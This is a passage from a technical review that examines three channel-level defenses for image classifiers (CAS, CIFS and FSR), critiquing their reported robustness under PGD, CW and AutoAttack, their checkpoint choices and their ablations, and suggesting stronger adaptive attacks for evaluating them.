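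The nearest thing to an independent check is *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which retrained CAS using its official code across three datasets, two architectures and three training schemes. In all 18 combinations, adding CAS lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points. With adversarial training on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, for example, CAS raised accuracy from 48.19% to 50.20% under CW but lowered it from 44.28% to 43.40% under AutoAttack.

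Gonçalves and colleagues were also proposing a competing module, and they did not design an attack for CAS. Still, they were the second group to find that CAS appeared to help under a standard attack but did slight harm under a stronger one. They also found lower clean accuracy with CAS in all 18 combinations, whereas both earlier groups had found higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The gain in clean accuracy, which had seemed the most promising result for CAS, may therefore depend on the details of training.

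## Channel-wise importance-based feature selection

Yan and colleagues attacked CAS in the paper that introduced their own defense, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS). CIFS also attaches auxiliary classifiers to the network and multiplies the channels by a mask. Unlike CAS, it uses only non-negative multipliers and builds each mask from the auxiliary classifier's top two classes instead of one.

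### Relevant channels

Yan and colleagues define a channel's relevance to a class as the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the channel's activation. They call a channel positively relevant if raising its activation raises the logit, and negatively relevant otherwise. In the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18, a channel's relevance to a class is its weight for that class in the final linear classifier.

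Yan and colleagues sorted the 512 channels by their weight for a class, a more meaningful order than the activation counts used in CAS. In a normally trained network, clean images mostly activated the positively relevant channels, while attacked images tended to increase the activation of the negatively relevant ones. Adversarial training reduced this mismatch, but about 150 channels near the bottom of the order were still much more active on attacked images than on clean ones.

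Under PGD-20, the adversarially trained network classified 69.0% of automobiles correctly but only 16.7% of cats. Channels with larger weights generally had larger activations for automobiles, whereas the most active channels for cats ranked only between 26th and 125th by weight.

From these observations, they hypothesize that a network becomes more robust if it suppresses negatively relevant channels and if its channels' activations follow their relevance.

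These observations are weaker evidence than they seem. The raised channels may be a result of misclassification rather than its cause, as with the uniform activation behind CAS, since an attack that lowers the true class's logit must lower some channels with positive weights or raise some with negative weights. And if a class's most active channels don't have its largest weights, its logit is smaller than it could be, so that class should be easier to attack.

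Relevance also differs from robustness as Ilyas and colleagues define it, which depends on how an attacker can change a feature. A weight measures how much the feature counts. If an attacker can easily lower the activation of a channel with a large positive weight, the channel is a liability, but CIFS would still promote it.

### From relevance to a mask

Yan and colleagues estimate the relevance of an intermediate channel with an auxiliary classifier, which they call a probe network, in place of the later layers. The most direct method would be to run the rest of the network and take the gradient of its final prediction with respect to the channel. But the network would then have to run the same layers again on the rescaled channels, and training would require differentiating a gradient. With several modules, it would require third-order derivatives, which they expected to make training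 unstable.

The calculation has three steps. First, the auxiliary classifier $A$ takes the layer's activations $z$ and produces a logit for each class. Second, the module picks the $k$ classes with the largest logits, a set written here as $Y_k$, and calculates how their sum would change if every position in channel $i$ rose by the same small amount $\delta_i$:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial \delta_i} \sum_{c \in Y_k} A(z + \delta)_c \,\Bigg|_{\delta = 0}$$

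This is the relevance of channel $i$. In training, the true class replaces the top-ranked class in $Y_k$.

Third, a function turns the relevance into a non-negative multiplier $m_i$. Yan and colleagues tried three:

$$\text{sigmoid:}\quad m_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha g_i}} \qquad\quad \text{softplus:}\quad m_i = \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln\left(1 + e^{\alpha g_i}\right) \qquad\quad \text{softmax:}\quad m_i = \frac{e^{g_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{g_j/T}}$$

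The module uses an $\alpha$ of 10 for the sigmoid and 5 for the softplus, and a temperature $T$ of 1. It multiplies each channel by its $m_i$ and passes the result to the next layer.

If the auxiliary classifier is linear and works on channel averages, as in CAS, the gradient is just a sum of weights. For $k = 2$ and top classes $c_1$ and $c_2$,

$$g_i = M_{i,c_1} + M_{i,c_2}$$

With $k = 1$ and no function applied afterwards, this would be the CAS mask.

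Suppose the auxiliary classifier ranks cat and dog highest for some image, and the layer has four channels.

| Channel | Cat weight | Dog weight | Relevance | Sigmoid | Softplus | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

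The sigmoid works almost like a switch. It keeps channels 1 and 2 at full strength, slightly reduces channel 3 and removes channel 4. The softplus also removes channel 4, but it scales the others roughly in proportion to their relevance. The softmax multipliers add up to one. Of the three functions, the softmax suppresses channel 4 least here, leaving it about a fifth of channel 1's multiplier. In a real layer with widely spread relevances, the softmax would give nearly all the weight to a few channels.

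Channel 2 shows a problem with adding the two classes together. If an attacker is trying to get an image of a cat classified as a dog, channel 2 is evidence for the wrong answer, and under the hypothesis, CIFS should suppress it. But because dog is one of the top two classes, the channel's relevance is positive and all three functions keep much of it. CIFS mainly suppresses channels that matter to neither of the top two classes.

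### Testing the hypothesis with the three functions

Yan and colleagues used the sigmoid to test the first part of the hypothesis and the softplus and softmax to test the second. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each function. Under PGD-20, accuracy was 46.64% without CIFS, 49.87% with the sigmoid, 50.38% with the softplus and 51.23% with the softmax. They concluded that both parts were correct.

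The sigmoid provided 3.2 of the 4.6 points gained. The further gains of 0.5 and 0.9 points could partly be variation between training runs, because there is only one figure for each function. With the softmax, accuracy on cats rose from 16.7% to 22.3%, and on deer, another weak class, from 25.5% to 28.8%.

The softmax was the best of the three functions, but it is poorly suited to confirming a hypothesis about negatively relevant channels because it ignores the distinction between positive and negative relevance that motivated the design. Adding 1 to every relevance in the table would make all four channels positively relevant without changing the softmax multipliers.

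The sign is also somewhat arbitrary. If a linear auxiliary classifier's weights for one channel all rise by 0.5, every class's logit rises equally and the predicted probabilities stay the same. But for $k = 2$, the channel's relevance rises by 1, which could change it from negative to positive. Weight decay discourages such shifts, but the classification task doesn't rule them out.

Plots of the activations show that CIFS suppresses channels, which Yan and colleagues had said was missing for CAS. On airplane images, the plain network's low-weight channels had average activations above 10% of the largest channel's and activated on more than 40% of images. With the sigmoid, most low-weight channels had average activations below 5% of the largest channel's. The softplus and softmax networks relied on a few channels and gave most of the others weights close to zero.

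But a mask could improve robustness without suppressing the right channels. Bai and colleagues at least trained a network with the auxiliary loss and no rescaling. Yan and colleagues report no such control for CIFS, nor one that applies the same multipliers to randomly chosen channels. Without these controls, we can't tell how much of the gain depends on relevance and how much on the additional losses or on using fewer channels. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to explain, other than intuitively, why adjusting the channels helps.

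### Why CIFS uses two classes

An attack usually leaves the true class near the top of the model's ranking. In the adversarially trained ResNet-18 without CIFS, the true class ranked first for 46.62% of images under PGD-20, in the top two for 71.71%, and in the top three for 81.60%. A mask based only on the top class would therefore use the wrong class for more than half of the attacked images. Yan and colleagues also cite evidence that an attacked image's predicted class tends to be similar to the true one, such as dog for cat, so that many of the channels relevant to one are useful for the other.

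They trained networks with $k$ set to 1, 2 and 3 and measured their accuracy under PGD-20.

| Classes used | Clean accuracy | Auxiliary accuracy when the attack targets it | Final accuracy under the same attack | Final accuracy under the adaptive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.63% | 47.24% | 47.24% | 47.24% |
| 2 | 83.86% | 48.72% | 54.96% | 51.23% |
| 3 | 83.49% | 47.59% | 55.39% | 49.91% |

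With one class, all three figures under attack are the same. Whenever an adversarial example fooled the auxiliary classifier, it also fooled the final one, so the later layers added no protection. CAS has the same weakness, probably because its mask also leaks the label to the later layers during training.

When the mask uses the top two classes, it identifies only the pair, and the later layers still have to distinguish between them. The sum also treats both classes alike, so the mask changes only when another class enters the top two. Suppose the auxiliary classifier's logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.8 for dog and 0.5 for ship, and an attacker reverses the first two. A one-class mask would switch from the cat weights to the dog weights, but a two-class mask would stay the same.

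This probably explains most of the difference between CIFS and CAS under attack. The CAS mask jumps at the boundary between cat and dog, while the CIFS mask is constant near it, so the gradient of the final CIFS loss correctly shows how to move an input from one class to the other.

Yan and colleagues interpret the table differently. When the attack targeted the auxiliary classifier, final accuracy was 6.2 points higher than auxiliary accuracy, and they conclude that the mask had "purified" the features of those images. The evidence doesn't establish this, because an attack computed on one classifier often fails on another, even if they share most of their layers. A network with an auxiliary classifier and no mask might show a similar gap. The result does show that the final prediction no longer simply copies the auxiliary one.

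Using one class raised clean accuracy from 84.56% to 87.63%, but using two lowered it to 83.86%. Using three gave slightly lower accuracy than two on both clean and attacked images, which Yan and colleagues attribute to noise from irrelevant classes.

### Other design choices

The main experiments use the softmax, the top two classes and a CIFS module after each of the last two residual blocks. The last module's auxiliary classifier is linear, while the earlier module's is a small two-layer network because classes are harder to separate there. Using linear classifiers in both modules gave slightly higher accuracy under PGD-100 (49.07% against 48.74%) but reduced clean accuracy from 83.86% to 81.52%.

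Two CIFS modules improved robustness much more than one. Under PGD-100, the network had 44.72% accuracy without CIFS, 45.95% with a module after the last block only, 44.81% with one after the block before it only, and 48.74% with both. The 4.0-point gain from using both is about three times the sum of their separate gains. Yan and colleagues suggest that the second module further refines the features selected by the first. The figures don't test this explanation, and a difference in how fast each network overfits could also contribute.

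CIFS is also sensitive to $\beta$, which sets the weight of the auxiliary losses in training. Yan and colleagues used $\beta = 2$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the auxiliary classifiers were unreliable and clean accuracy fell to 75.22%. At $\beta = 100$, the final classifier performed worse, and accuracy under PGD-100 was 43.12%, lower than without CIFS. CIFS adds little computation. An epoch of adversarial training took 172 seconds with it and 166 seconds without it.

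### How well the attacks work on CIFS

Yan and colleagues attacked CIFS with the same adaptive loss they used on CAS, varying how much weight it gave the auxiliary classifiers.

| What the attack targets | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only ($\beta = 0$) | 52.64% | 49.94% |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 51.40% | 49.42% |
| $\beta = 1$ | 51.28% | 48.74% |
| $\beta = 2$ | 51.23% | 48.79% |
| $\beta = 10$ | 51.27% | 48.70% |
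| $\beta = 100$ | 51.41% | 48.80% |
| Both auxiliary classifiers only | 51.45% | 48.82% |
| First auxiliary classifier only | 54.96% | 52.82% |
| Second auxiliary classifier only | 52.30% | 50.03% |

These results look much more reliable than those for CAS. An attack on the final output alone came within 1.3 points of the strongest PGD-100 attack, whereas on CAS it failed completely. More steps made the attack stronger in every row. The single-step FGSM attack was weaker than either version of PGD, leaving accuracy at 58.86% or higher. The loss used in training, with $\beta = 2$, is also close to the most damaging one, so the network probably trained on reasonably strong attacks.

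In Yan and colleagues' own PGD-100 tests, every setting from $\beta = 1$ upwards that attacked both auxiliary classifiers gave a result between 48.70% and 48.82%. This contradicts their claim that an attacker has to search exhaustively for a good loss.

#### Gradients through the mask

The paper, Yan's thesis, and the README for Yan and colleagues' code do not state whether the attacks on CIFS differentiated through the mask.

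Differentiating through the mask may give the attacker almost nothing. With a linear auxiliary classifier, the relevance depends on the image only through which two classes score highest. While those two classes stay the same, the mask is constant and its derivative is zero. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so such a module has only 45 possible masks. The two-layer auxiliary classifier is more flexible, but if it uses ReLU, its gradient is also constant over small regions of its input.

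A stronger attack would therefore have to change which classes are in the top two. The adaptive loss does this only indirectly, by raising the auxiliary classifier's cross-entropy loss. An attacker can raise that loss by moving the true class from first place to second, which leaves the mask unchanged. To remove the true class from the mask, the attacker has to push it to third place, for example by maximising the auxiliary logit of the second-strongest wrong class minus that of the true class. Another option is backward pass differentiable approximation, which would replace the top two with a smooth average over all classes on the backward pass.

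Pushing the true class to third place takes a larger change, so it might fail within the budget. If it succeeded, the later layers would receive a mask built entirely from wrong classes, which never happens in training because the true class is always included. The true class stayed in the top two for 71.71% of attacked images, but those attacks aimed only to remove it from first place, so the figure doesn't show how often an attack aiming for third place would fail. Yan and colleagues report no attack of this kind, so the accuracy of CIFS under its worst case is unknown.

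### The last and the best checkpoint

At the last checkpoint, CIFS made both CIFAR-10 networks more robust under all four attacks. The table includes the full results from the conference slides by Yan and colleagues and lists accuracy without CIFS, then with it. The wide network has 28 layers.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.56 → 83.86% | 55.11 → 58.86% | 46.62 → 51.23% | 45.95 → 50.16% | 44.72 → 48.70% |
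| Wide network | 87.29 → 85.56% | 58.50 → 61.34% | 49.17 → 53.74% | 48.68 → 53.20% | 47.08 → 51.51% |

CIFS's gains of around four points are more believable than CAS's because they are similar under each iterative attack, while CAS's ranged from almost nothing to 40 points. But both networks without CIFS had overfitted by the end of training. The next table compares the checkpoints under PGD-100 and adds the results for SVHN.

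| Network and dataset | Without CIFS, best | Without CIFS, last | With CIFS, best | With CIFS, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.47% | 44.72% | 49.76% | 48.70% |
| Wide network, CIFAR-10 | 54.17% | 47.08% | 52.03% | 51.51% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 47.59% | 45.81% | 48.36% | 47.49% |

CIFS improved the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy by 4.0 points at the last checkpoint but by only 0.3 at the best. The other 3.7 points reflect a smaller drop between the best and last checkpoints, which was 1.1 points with CIFS and 4.8 without it. For the wide network, CIFS lowered the best accuracy by 2.1 points. In all three rows, the best checkpoint without CIFS was at least slightly more robust than the last one with it, so stopping early would have achieved as much as adding CIFS and training to the end.

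At the best checkpoint, CIFS improved the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 by 1.3 points under PGD-20 and 1.7 under CW, the shorter attacks, and improved the SVHN network by 1.0 and 1.3. CIFS may therefore raise peak robustness slightly in the smaller network, but the benefit decreases with a longer attack.

On Fashion-MNIST, the last checkpoint with CIFS had 65.50% accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 63.36% for the best checkpoint without it. Early stopping doesn't explain that difference. Under a shorter PGD attack, however, the best checkpoint without CIFS was more accurate, at 67.63% compared with 66.59%.

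Yan and colleagues report the last checkpoint in their main results because, they say, networks tend to overfit, and they cite Rice and colleagues among others. This is a strange reason to take from Rice and colleagues, who found that early stopping matches nearly all the gains of newer training methods. Yan and colleagues give results for the best checkpoint in an appendix, and acknowledge that the wide network was more robust at that checkpoint without CIFS.

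They attribute the slower overfitting to CIFS switching off redundant channels, which leaves the network with less capacity to memorise the training attacks. Reduced capacity would also explain the wide network's lower peak, and it fits the activation plots, in which the softmax network relied on only a few channels. If this explanation is right, CIFS acts more as a regulariser than as a filter for channels that an attacker has corrupted, and other ways of limiting capacity might work equally well. CAS also slowed overfitting, so the effect may come from something the two designs share, such as the auxiliary losses. However, the best CAS checkpoint was less robust than the plain network's.

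A network that stays robust to the end of training has some practical value, since nobody has to choose when to stop. But choosing a checkpoint takes little work and only some held-out images.

### Other training schemes

If CIFS corrected a weakness of the network itself, it should help with various training schemes. Yan and colleagues describe it as independent of the training strategy and tested it with two more, TRADES and friendly adversarial training (FAT), which trains the network on attacks that become gradually stronger. The table shows results for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, again without and with CIFS.

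| Training scheme | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.56 → 83.86% | 55.11 → 58.86% | 46.62 → 51.23% | 44.72 → 48.74% |
| FAT | 87.16 → 86.35% | 56.43 → 59.47% | 47.64 → 51.68% | 45.35 → 49.52% |
| TRADES | 83.96 → 85.20% | 57.09 → 54.76% | 50.27 → 46.13% | 48.83 → 43.65% |

Adding CIFS to FAT raised accuracy under PGD-100 by 4.2 points, about as much as adding it to standard adversarial training. Adding it to TRADES lowered accuracy by 5.2 points. TRADES without CIFS did as well under PGD-100 as standard adversarial training with CIFS, so changing the training scheme alone gave the same improvement as adding CIFS.

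Yan and colleagues report the TRADES result in an appendix and don't explain it. The mask may interfere with the TRADES penalty on differences between clean and attacked predictions. If the true class helps determine both masks in training, the two predictions will agree more than they would at test time. The penalty is then too easy to satisfy, and the network learns less from it. Whatever the cause, the drop with TRADES is larger than any gain CIFS achieved on CIFAR-10 under PGD-100, so it is hard to call the hypothesis confirmed in general.

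### AutoAttack on part of the test set

Yan and colleagues also tested the last checkpoints with Auto-PGD and Square Attack, as they did for CAS, again using 2,000 images for CIFAR-10.

| Network and dataset | Without CIFS | With CIFS | Gain | Gain under PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 44.00% | 46.20% | 2.20 | 3.98 |
| Wide network, CIFAR-10 | 47.20% | 49.75% | 2.55 | 4.43 |
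| ResNet-18, SVHN | 40.60% | 42.10% | 1.50 | 1.68 |

CIFS was ahead in every case, but on CIFAR-10 the gains were a little over half as large as under PGD-100. The gain for the ResNet-18 amounts to 44 of the 2,000 images. Sampling alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the exact gain is uncertain. But the three networks agree, so the difference at the last checkpoint is probably real.

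The tests omitted FAB and at least one of the two Auto-PGD attacks, so the true AutoAttack figures could be lower, with or without CIFS. More seriously, they covered only the last checkpoint. At the best checkpoint, CIFS raised the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-100 by only 0.3 points. If AutoAttack reduced that gain by as much as it did at the last checkpoint, the network would be less robust with CIFS than without it. Gonçalves and colleagues later included CIFS in a wider comparison under AutoAttack.

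## Feature separation and recalibration

CAS and CIFS both suppress suspect channels. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) argue in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* that this throws away useful information. Their module, feature separation and recalibration (FSR), scores every activation, picks out those that seem to support a wrong class, and uses a small network to correct them.

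### The case for repair

In Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment, non-robust features helped with classification. Kim and colleagues infer from this that a network's non-robust activations also contain cues to the correct class, and that a defense loses these cues when it deactivates those activations.

The analogy is loose because the non-robust features in the relabelling experiment indicated the class that the perturbation targeted. On an attacked image, that is the attacker's class, but a defense needs the true class. Information about the true class might survive if the attack changes some activations only partly, or if its changes follow a pattern that a network can learn to undo.

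Kim and colleagues map the image regions that influence each set of activations. On an attacked picture of a horse, the robust activations respond to a leg and the corrected ones to the body. A few pictures can't show how often this happens, so the argument for the method depends on the ablations.

### Separating the activations

The module receives a feature map $f$ with $C$ channels of height $H$ and width $W$. The Separation Net, a network of three convolutional layers, outputs a map $r$ of the same size that scores each activation. A higher score is supposed to mean a more robust activation.

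Like stochastic activation pruning, FSR therefore scores individual activations rather than whole channels. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the module follows the last block, which outputs 512 channels of 4 by 4 positions. It produces 8,192 scores, so it can treat two positions in the same channel in opposite ways. The extra detail may matter less than it seems, because the final classifier still receives only the 512 channel averages.

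The mask comes from a function called the Gumbel softmax:

$$m = \frac{e^{(\ln \sigma(r) + g_1)/\tau}}{e^{(\ln \sigma(r) + g_1)/\tau} + e^{(\ln (1 - \sigma(r)) + g_2)/\tau}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $\tau$ is a temperature of 0.1, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are random numbers from the Gumbel distribution. Since $\ln \sigma(r) - \ln(1-\sigma(r)) = r$, the formula simplifies to

$$m = \sigma\left(\frac{r + g_1 - g_2}{\tau}\right)$$

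This is the smooth on-off switch from adversarial neural pruning, except that FSR computes $r$ separately for each image.

The mask is random only in training. At test time, Kim and colleagues set $g_1$ and $g_2$ to the same fixed value, so they cancel and the mask is $\sigma(10r)$. For example, an activation with a score of 0.5 has about a 62% chance of landing on the robust side in each training pass, but at test time its multiplier is always 0.99. An attacker therefore has no randomness to average over, and the published evaluation includes no attack that averages over random masks.

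The mask splits the feature map into a robust part and a non-robust part:

$$f^+ = m \odot f \qquad\qquad f^- = (1 - m) \odot f$$

To give the scores a meaning, Kim and colleagues attach an auxiliary classifier that makes one prediction from each part, $p^+$ and $p^-$. The separation loss over $N$ classes is

$$L_{\mathrm{sep}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( y_i \log p_i^+ + y'_i \log p_i^- \right)$$

where $y$ is the true label and $y'$ is the wrong class that the final classifier ranks highest. The loss is low when the robust part identifies the true class and the non-robust part leads to the most likely mistake. If the network partly mistakes a cat for a dog, the Separation Net learns to send the evidence for a cat to $f^+$ and the evidence for a dog to $f^-$.

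This design avoids some weaknesses of CAS. Only the loss uses the true label, so the mask doesn't pass the label to later layers during training. At test time, the mask doesn't depend on a discrete choice of class, and the network doesn't need the auxiliary classifier.

However, every image has a highest-ranked wrong class, even a clean, correctly classified one, so the loss always pushes the Separation Net to identify some activations as evidence for a mistake. The scores also reflect which class an activation supports, much like relevance in CIFS, rather than how easily an attacker can change it.

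### Correcting the non-robust part

A second small network, the Recalibration Net $R$, takes the non-robust part and computes a correction. The module applies the correction only where the mask has marked activations as non-robust:

$$\tilde f^- = f^- + (1 - m) \odot R(f^-)$$

The same auxiliary classifier makes a prediction $\tilde p^-$ from the corrected part, and the recalibration loss rewards it for finding the true class:

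$$L_{\mathrm{rec}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \log \tilde p_i^-$$

The module then adds the robust part and the corrected part and passes the sum to the next layer. Because $f^+ + f^- = f$, this output is

$$\tilde f = f + (1 - m) \odot R(f^-)$$

Written this way, FSR removes nothing. It passes on the original feature map, including any false activations, and adds a correction to it.

An invented example with three activations shows the calculation at test time.

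| Value | Score | Mask | Robust part | Non-robust part | Output of $R$ | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 2.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.4 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.7 | 1.57 |

The activation with the worst score changes most, and here it increases. To cancel a false activation, $R$ would have to output a negative number. Kim and colleagues describe the Recalibration Net as three blocks that each end in a ReLU. If that includes the last block, the correction is never negative, and FSR can only raise activations. FSR could still prevent a misclassification by adding enough evidence for the true class to outweigh that for the wrong one.

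The network and the module learn together. With modules in a set of layers $I$, the total loss is

$$L = L_{\mathrm{cls}} + \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{l \in I} \left( \lambda_{\mathrm{sep}} L^l_{\mathrm{sep}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{rec}} L^l_{\mathrm{rec}} \right)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the loss of whichever adversarial training scheme FSR joins. The main experiments use one module and set both weights to 1. The module adds 1.26 million parameters to the 11.17 million of a ResNet-18, and an epoch of adversarial training takes 120 seconds with it and 114 without.

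### Reported gains

The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, first without FSR and then with it. The "worst of four" column counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under FGSM, PGD-20, PGD-100 and CW.

| Training scheme | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW | Worst of four | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.02 → 81.46% | 48.22 → 52.47% | 46.37 → 51.02% | 47.38 → 49.44% | 45.51 → 48.34% | 44.11 → 46.41% |
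| TRADES | 86.31 → 84.49% | 50.74 → 52.27% | 49.44 → 51.28% | 48.66 → 49.92% | 47.89 → 49.28% | 46.81 → 48.45% |
| MART | 82.73 → 83.28% | 50.88 → 54.80% | 49.15 → 53.69% | 47.21 → 48.98% | 45.98 → 48.36% | 44.27 → 46.55% |

FSR gained 1.6 to 2.3 points under AutoAttack, slightly more than under CW in each case. This is much more encouraging than the results for CAS, whose large CW gains almost vanished under AutoAttack. Kim and colleagues also trained three rival modules with adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, feature denoising had 44.57% accuracy, CAS 44.23% and CIFS 43.94%, all within half a point of the network with no module. Gonçalves and colleagues later retrained FSR from its official code. It raised accuracy on the same task from 44.28% to 45.92% but fell below the baseline in some other settings.

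FSR's gains under PGD are less reliable. With adversarial training and MART, FSR gained about twice as much under PGD-100 as under AutoAttack. PGD-100 was a stronger attack than CW on the adversarially trained network without FSR, but a weaker one when FSR was added. PGD's cross-entropy loss seems to guide an attacker less well with FSR in place.

The improvement of up to 8.57 points reported in the abstract is for a VGG16 trained with TRADES on SVHN and attacked with PGD-20. The same network gained 4.8 points on the worst-of-four measure. The AutoAttack results cover only the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, so the original evaluation doesn't show how much of the SVHN gain would remain under AutoAttack.

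On the worst-of-four measure, Kim and colleagues found gains of 1.3 to 2.1 points for a wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 to 2.5 points for a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On CIFAR-100, the gains were all below one point. Kim and colleagues suggest that the small images in CIFAR-100 contain too little detail to distinguish cues for similar classes, such as boy and man.

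Adding FSR to adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points, more than it raised accuracy under AutoAttack. Kim and colleagues explain that clean images contain no malicious activations, so looking for them can only lose information. Adding FSR to MART, however, raised clean accuracy slightly.

The FSR paper doesn't say whether its figures come from the best or the last checkpoint, which matters because other modules mainly slowed robust overfitting. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Bai and colleagues reached 46.58% under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint without any module, slightly above FSR's 46.41%. Early stopping alone might therefore match FSR, but the two groups trained differently, so the comparison doesn't prove it.

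### Which parts of the module help

Kim and colleagues removed or replaced parts of FSR in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. One version, "Separation only", discards the non-robust part of the features, as a suppression defense would. Three others skip the Separation Net. One corrects every activation, another corrects a random selection, and the third corrects the smallest ones.

| Version | PGD-20 | CW | Worst of four | AutoAttack |
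|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 48.22% | 47.38% | 45.51% | 44.11% |
| Separation only | 50.06% | 49.41% | 47.32% | 44.96% |
| Correct every activation | 50.71% | 49.32% | 47.60% | 45.47% |
| Correct a random selection | 50.04% | 49.08% | 46.77% | not reported |
| Correct the smallest | 49.48% | 48.36% | 46.42% | not reported |
| Full FSR with an on-off mask | 49.21% | 48.74% | 46.91% | 44.26% |
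| Full FSR | 52.47% | 49.44% | 48.34% | 46.41% |

Under AutoAttack, separation alone gained 0.9 points, correcting every activation gained 1.4, and full FSR gained 2.3. A small extra network with its own loss can therefore provide more than half of FSR's gain without any scores.

Feature separation and recalibration was tested with a control that CIFS lacked, a comparison with random selection. The learned scores beat random selection by 1.6 points on the worst-of-four measure, which is fairly good evidence that they carry some information. They beat correcting everything by 0.7 points. Under CW that advantage was only 0.1 points, and separation alone did practically as well as the full module.

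Replacing the smooth mask with an on-off mask removed almost all of the gain under AutoAttack. Kim and colleagues say the smooth mask improves learning and prevents gradient masking. Better learning is probably the main reason for its advantage. A hard threshold passes no gradient, so the separation loss can't train the Separation Net without a substitute gradient. The network's choices would then be close to arbitrary, which fits the finding that the on-off mask and random selection gave similar results.

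#### Do the rejected activations hold useful cues?

Kim and colleagues also took the finished FSR network and passed only some of the activations to the final classifier.

| Activations passed on | Worst of four | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Robust part | 47.89% | 45.82% |
| Non-robust part, uncorrected | 33.11% | 28.39% |
| Non-robust part, corrected | 46.93% | 44.52% |
| Robust and corrected parts together | 48.34% | 46.41% |

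The uncorrected non-robust part still led to the right class for 28.39% of images under AutoAttack, compared with 10% for guessing. So the rejected activations retain some information about the true class, which the case for repairing them depends on.

A later defense gives similar evidence. In *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) also trained one part of the features to predict the highest-ranked wrong class, but that part still classified 39.05% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

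The information in the corrected part adds little to what the robust part already provides. Discarding the corrected part from the finished network lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.6 points, or 59 of the 10,000 test images. Training without the Recalibration Net lowered it by 1.5 points. Most of the Recalibration Net's benefit therefore seems to come from its influence on the rest of the network during training, rather than from cues it restores at test time. There is only one figure for each version, so variation between training runs could account for some of the difference.

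Recalibration raised the accuracy of the non-robust part, $f^-$, by 16 points, which Kim and colleagues take as proof that it recovers useful cues. Some of those cues may come from the robust part, because $f^-$ is close to zero wherever the Separation Net classified an activation as robust, and the pattern of near-zeros therefore carries information about that part. An experiment that gave the Recalibration Net the mask without the activation values would show how much of the gain comes from this pattern.

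Kim and colleagues also classified attacked images by finding the clean images with the most similar features. With the five closest matches, the robust part of the features gave 66.21% accuracy, the corrected part 66.34% and both together 70.91%. These figures are far above the network's own accuracy under attack, presumably because the attack targeted the network's classifier and not this comparison. They suggest that the corrected features resemble clean ones, but they don't measure robustness.

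Zhou and colleagues removed suspect features rather than repairing them. They fine-tuned an ordinary network on attacked images and pushed its features away from the part that predicted the wrong class. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.48% to 46.88% and clean accuracy from 83.93% to 84.63%, so removing suspect features doesn't always sacrifice useful information. The training differs too much from FSR's for a direct comparison.

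#### The choice of wrong class

In another ablation, Kim and colleagues changed the non-robust part's prediction target from the highest-ranked wrong class to a uniform distribution over the classes.

| Target for the non-robust part | Clean | PGD-100 | CW | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 85.02% | 46.37% | 47.38% | 45.51% |
| Uniform | 85.16% | 48.91% | 49.99% | 47.90% |
| Highest-ranked wrong class | 81.46% | 51.02% | 49.44% | 48.34% |

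They write that their choice gave the highest robustness under all attacks, but all three alternatives they tried did better under CW. The uniform target also kept clean accuracy at the baseline level. The wrong-class target gained 0.4 points on the worst-of-four measure but lost 3.7 on clean images.

With the uniform target, PGD-100 was a stronger attack than CW, as it was without the module. Only the wrong-class target reversed this order, making CW the stronger attack. Part of the wrong-class target's advantage probably comes from a weaker PGD attack, and the advantage might disappear under AutoAttack.

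As with CAS, the module's position mattered. Placing FSR after either of the first two blocks slightly lowered accuracy on the worst-of-four measure. Placing it after the third block raised accuracy by 0.8 points, and placing it after the fourth raised it by 2.8. Using modules after both raised it by only 1.4.

### Checks for gradient masking

Kim and colleagues report that accuracy fell as PGD took more steps and as the perturbation budget grew, reaching zero when the budget was unlimited. Both results are expected if the gradients are useful. They also report that white-box attacks were stronger than black-box ones, but their figures are less clear on this. DI-FGSM computes a perturbation on another network, here an ordinary ResNet-50, while randomly varying the image. The table again shows accuracy without and then with FSR.

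| Training scheme | PGD-100 | DI-FGSM | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.37 → 51.02% | 46.56 → 50.50% | 39.55 → 52.65% |
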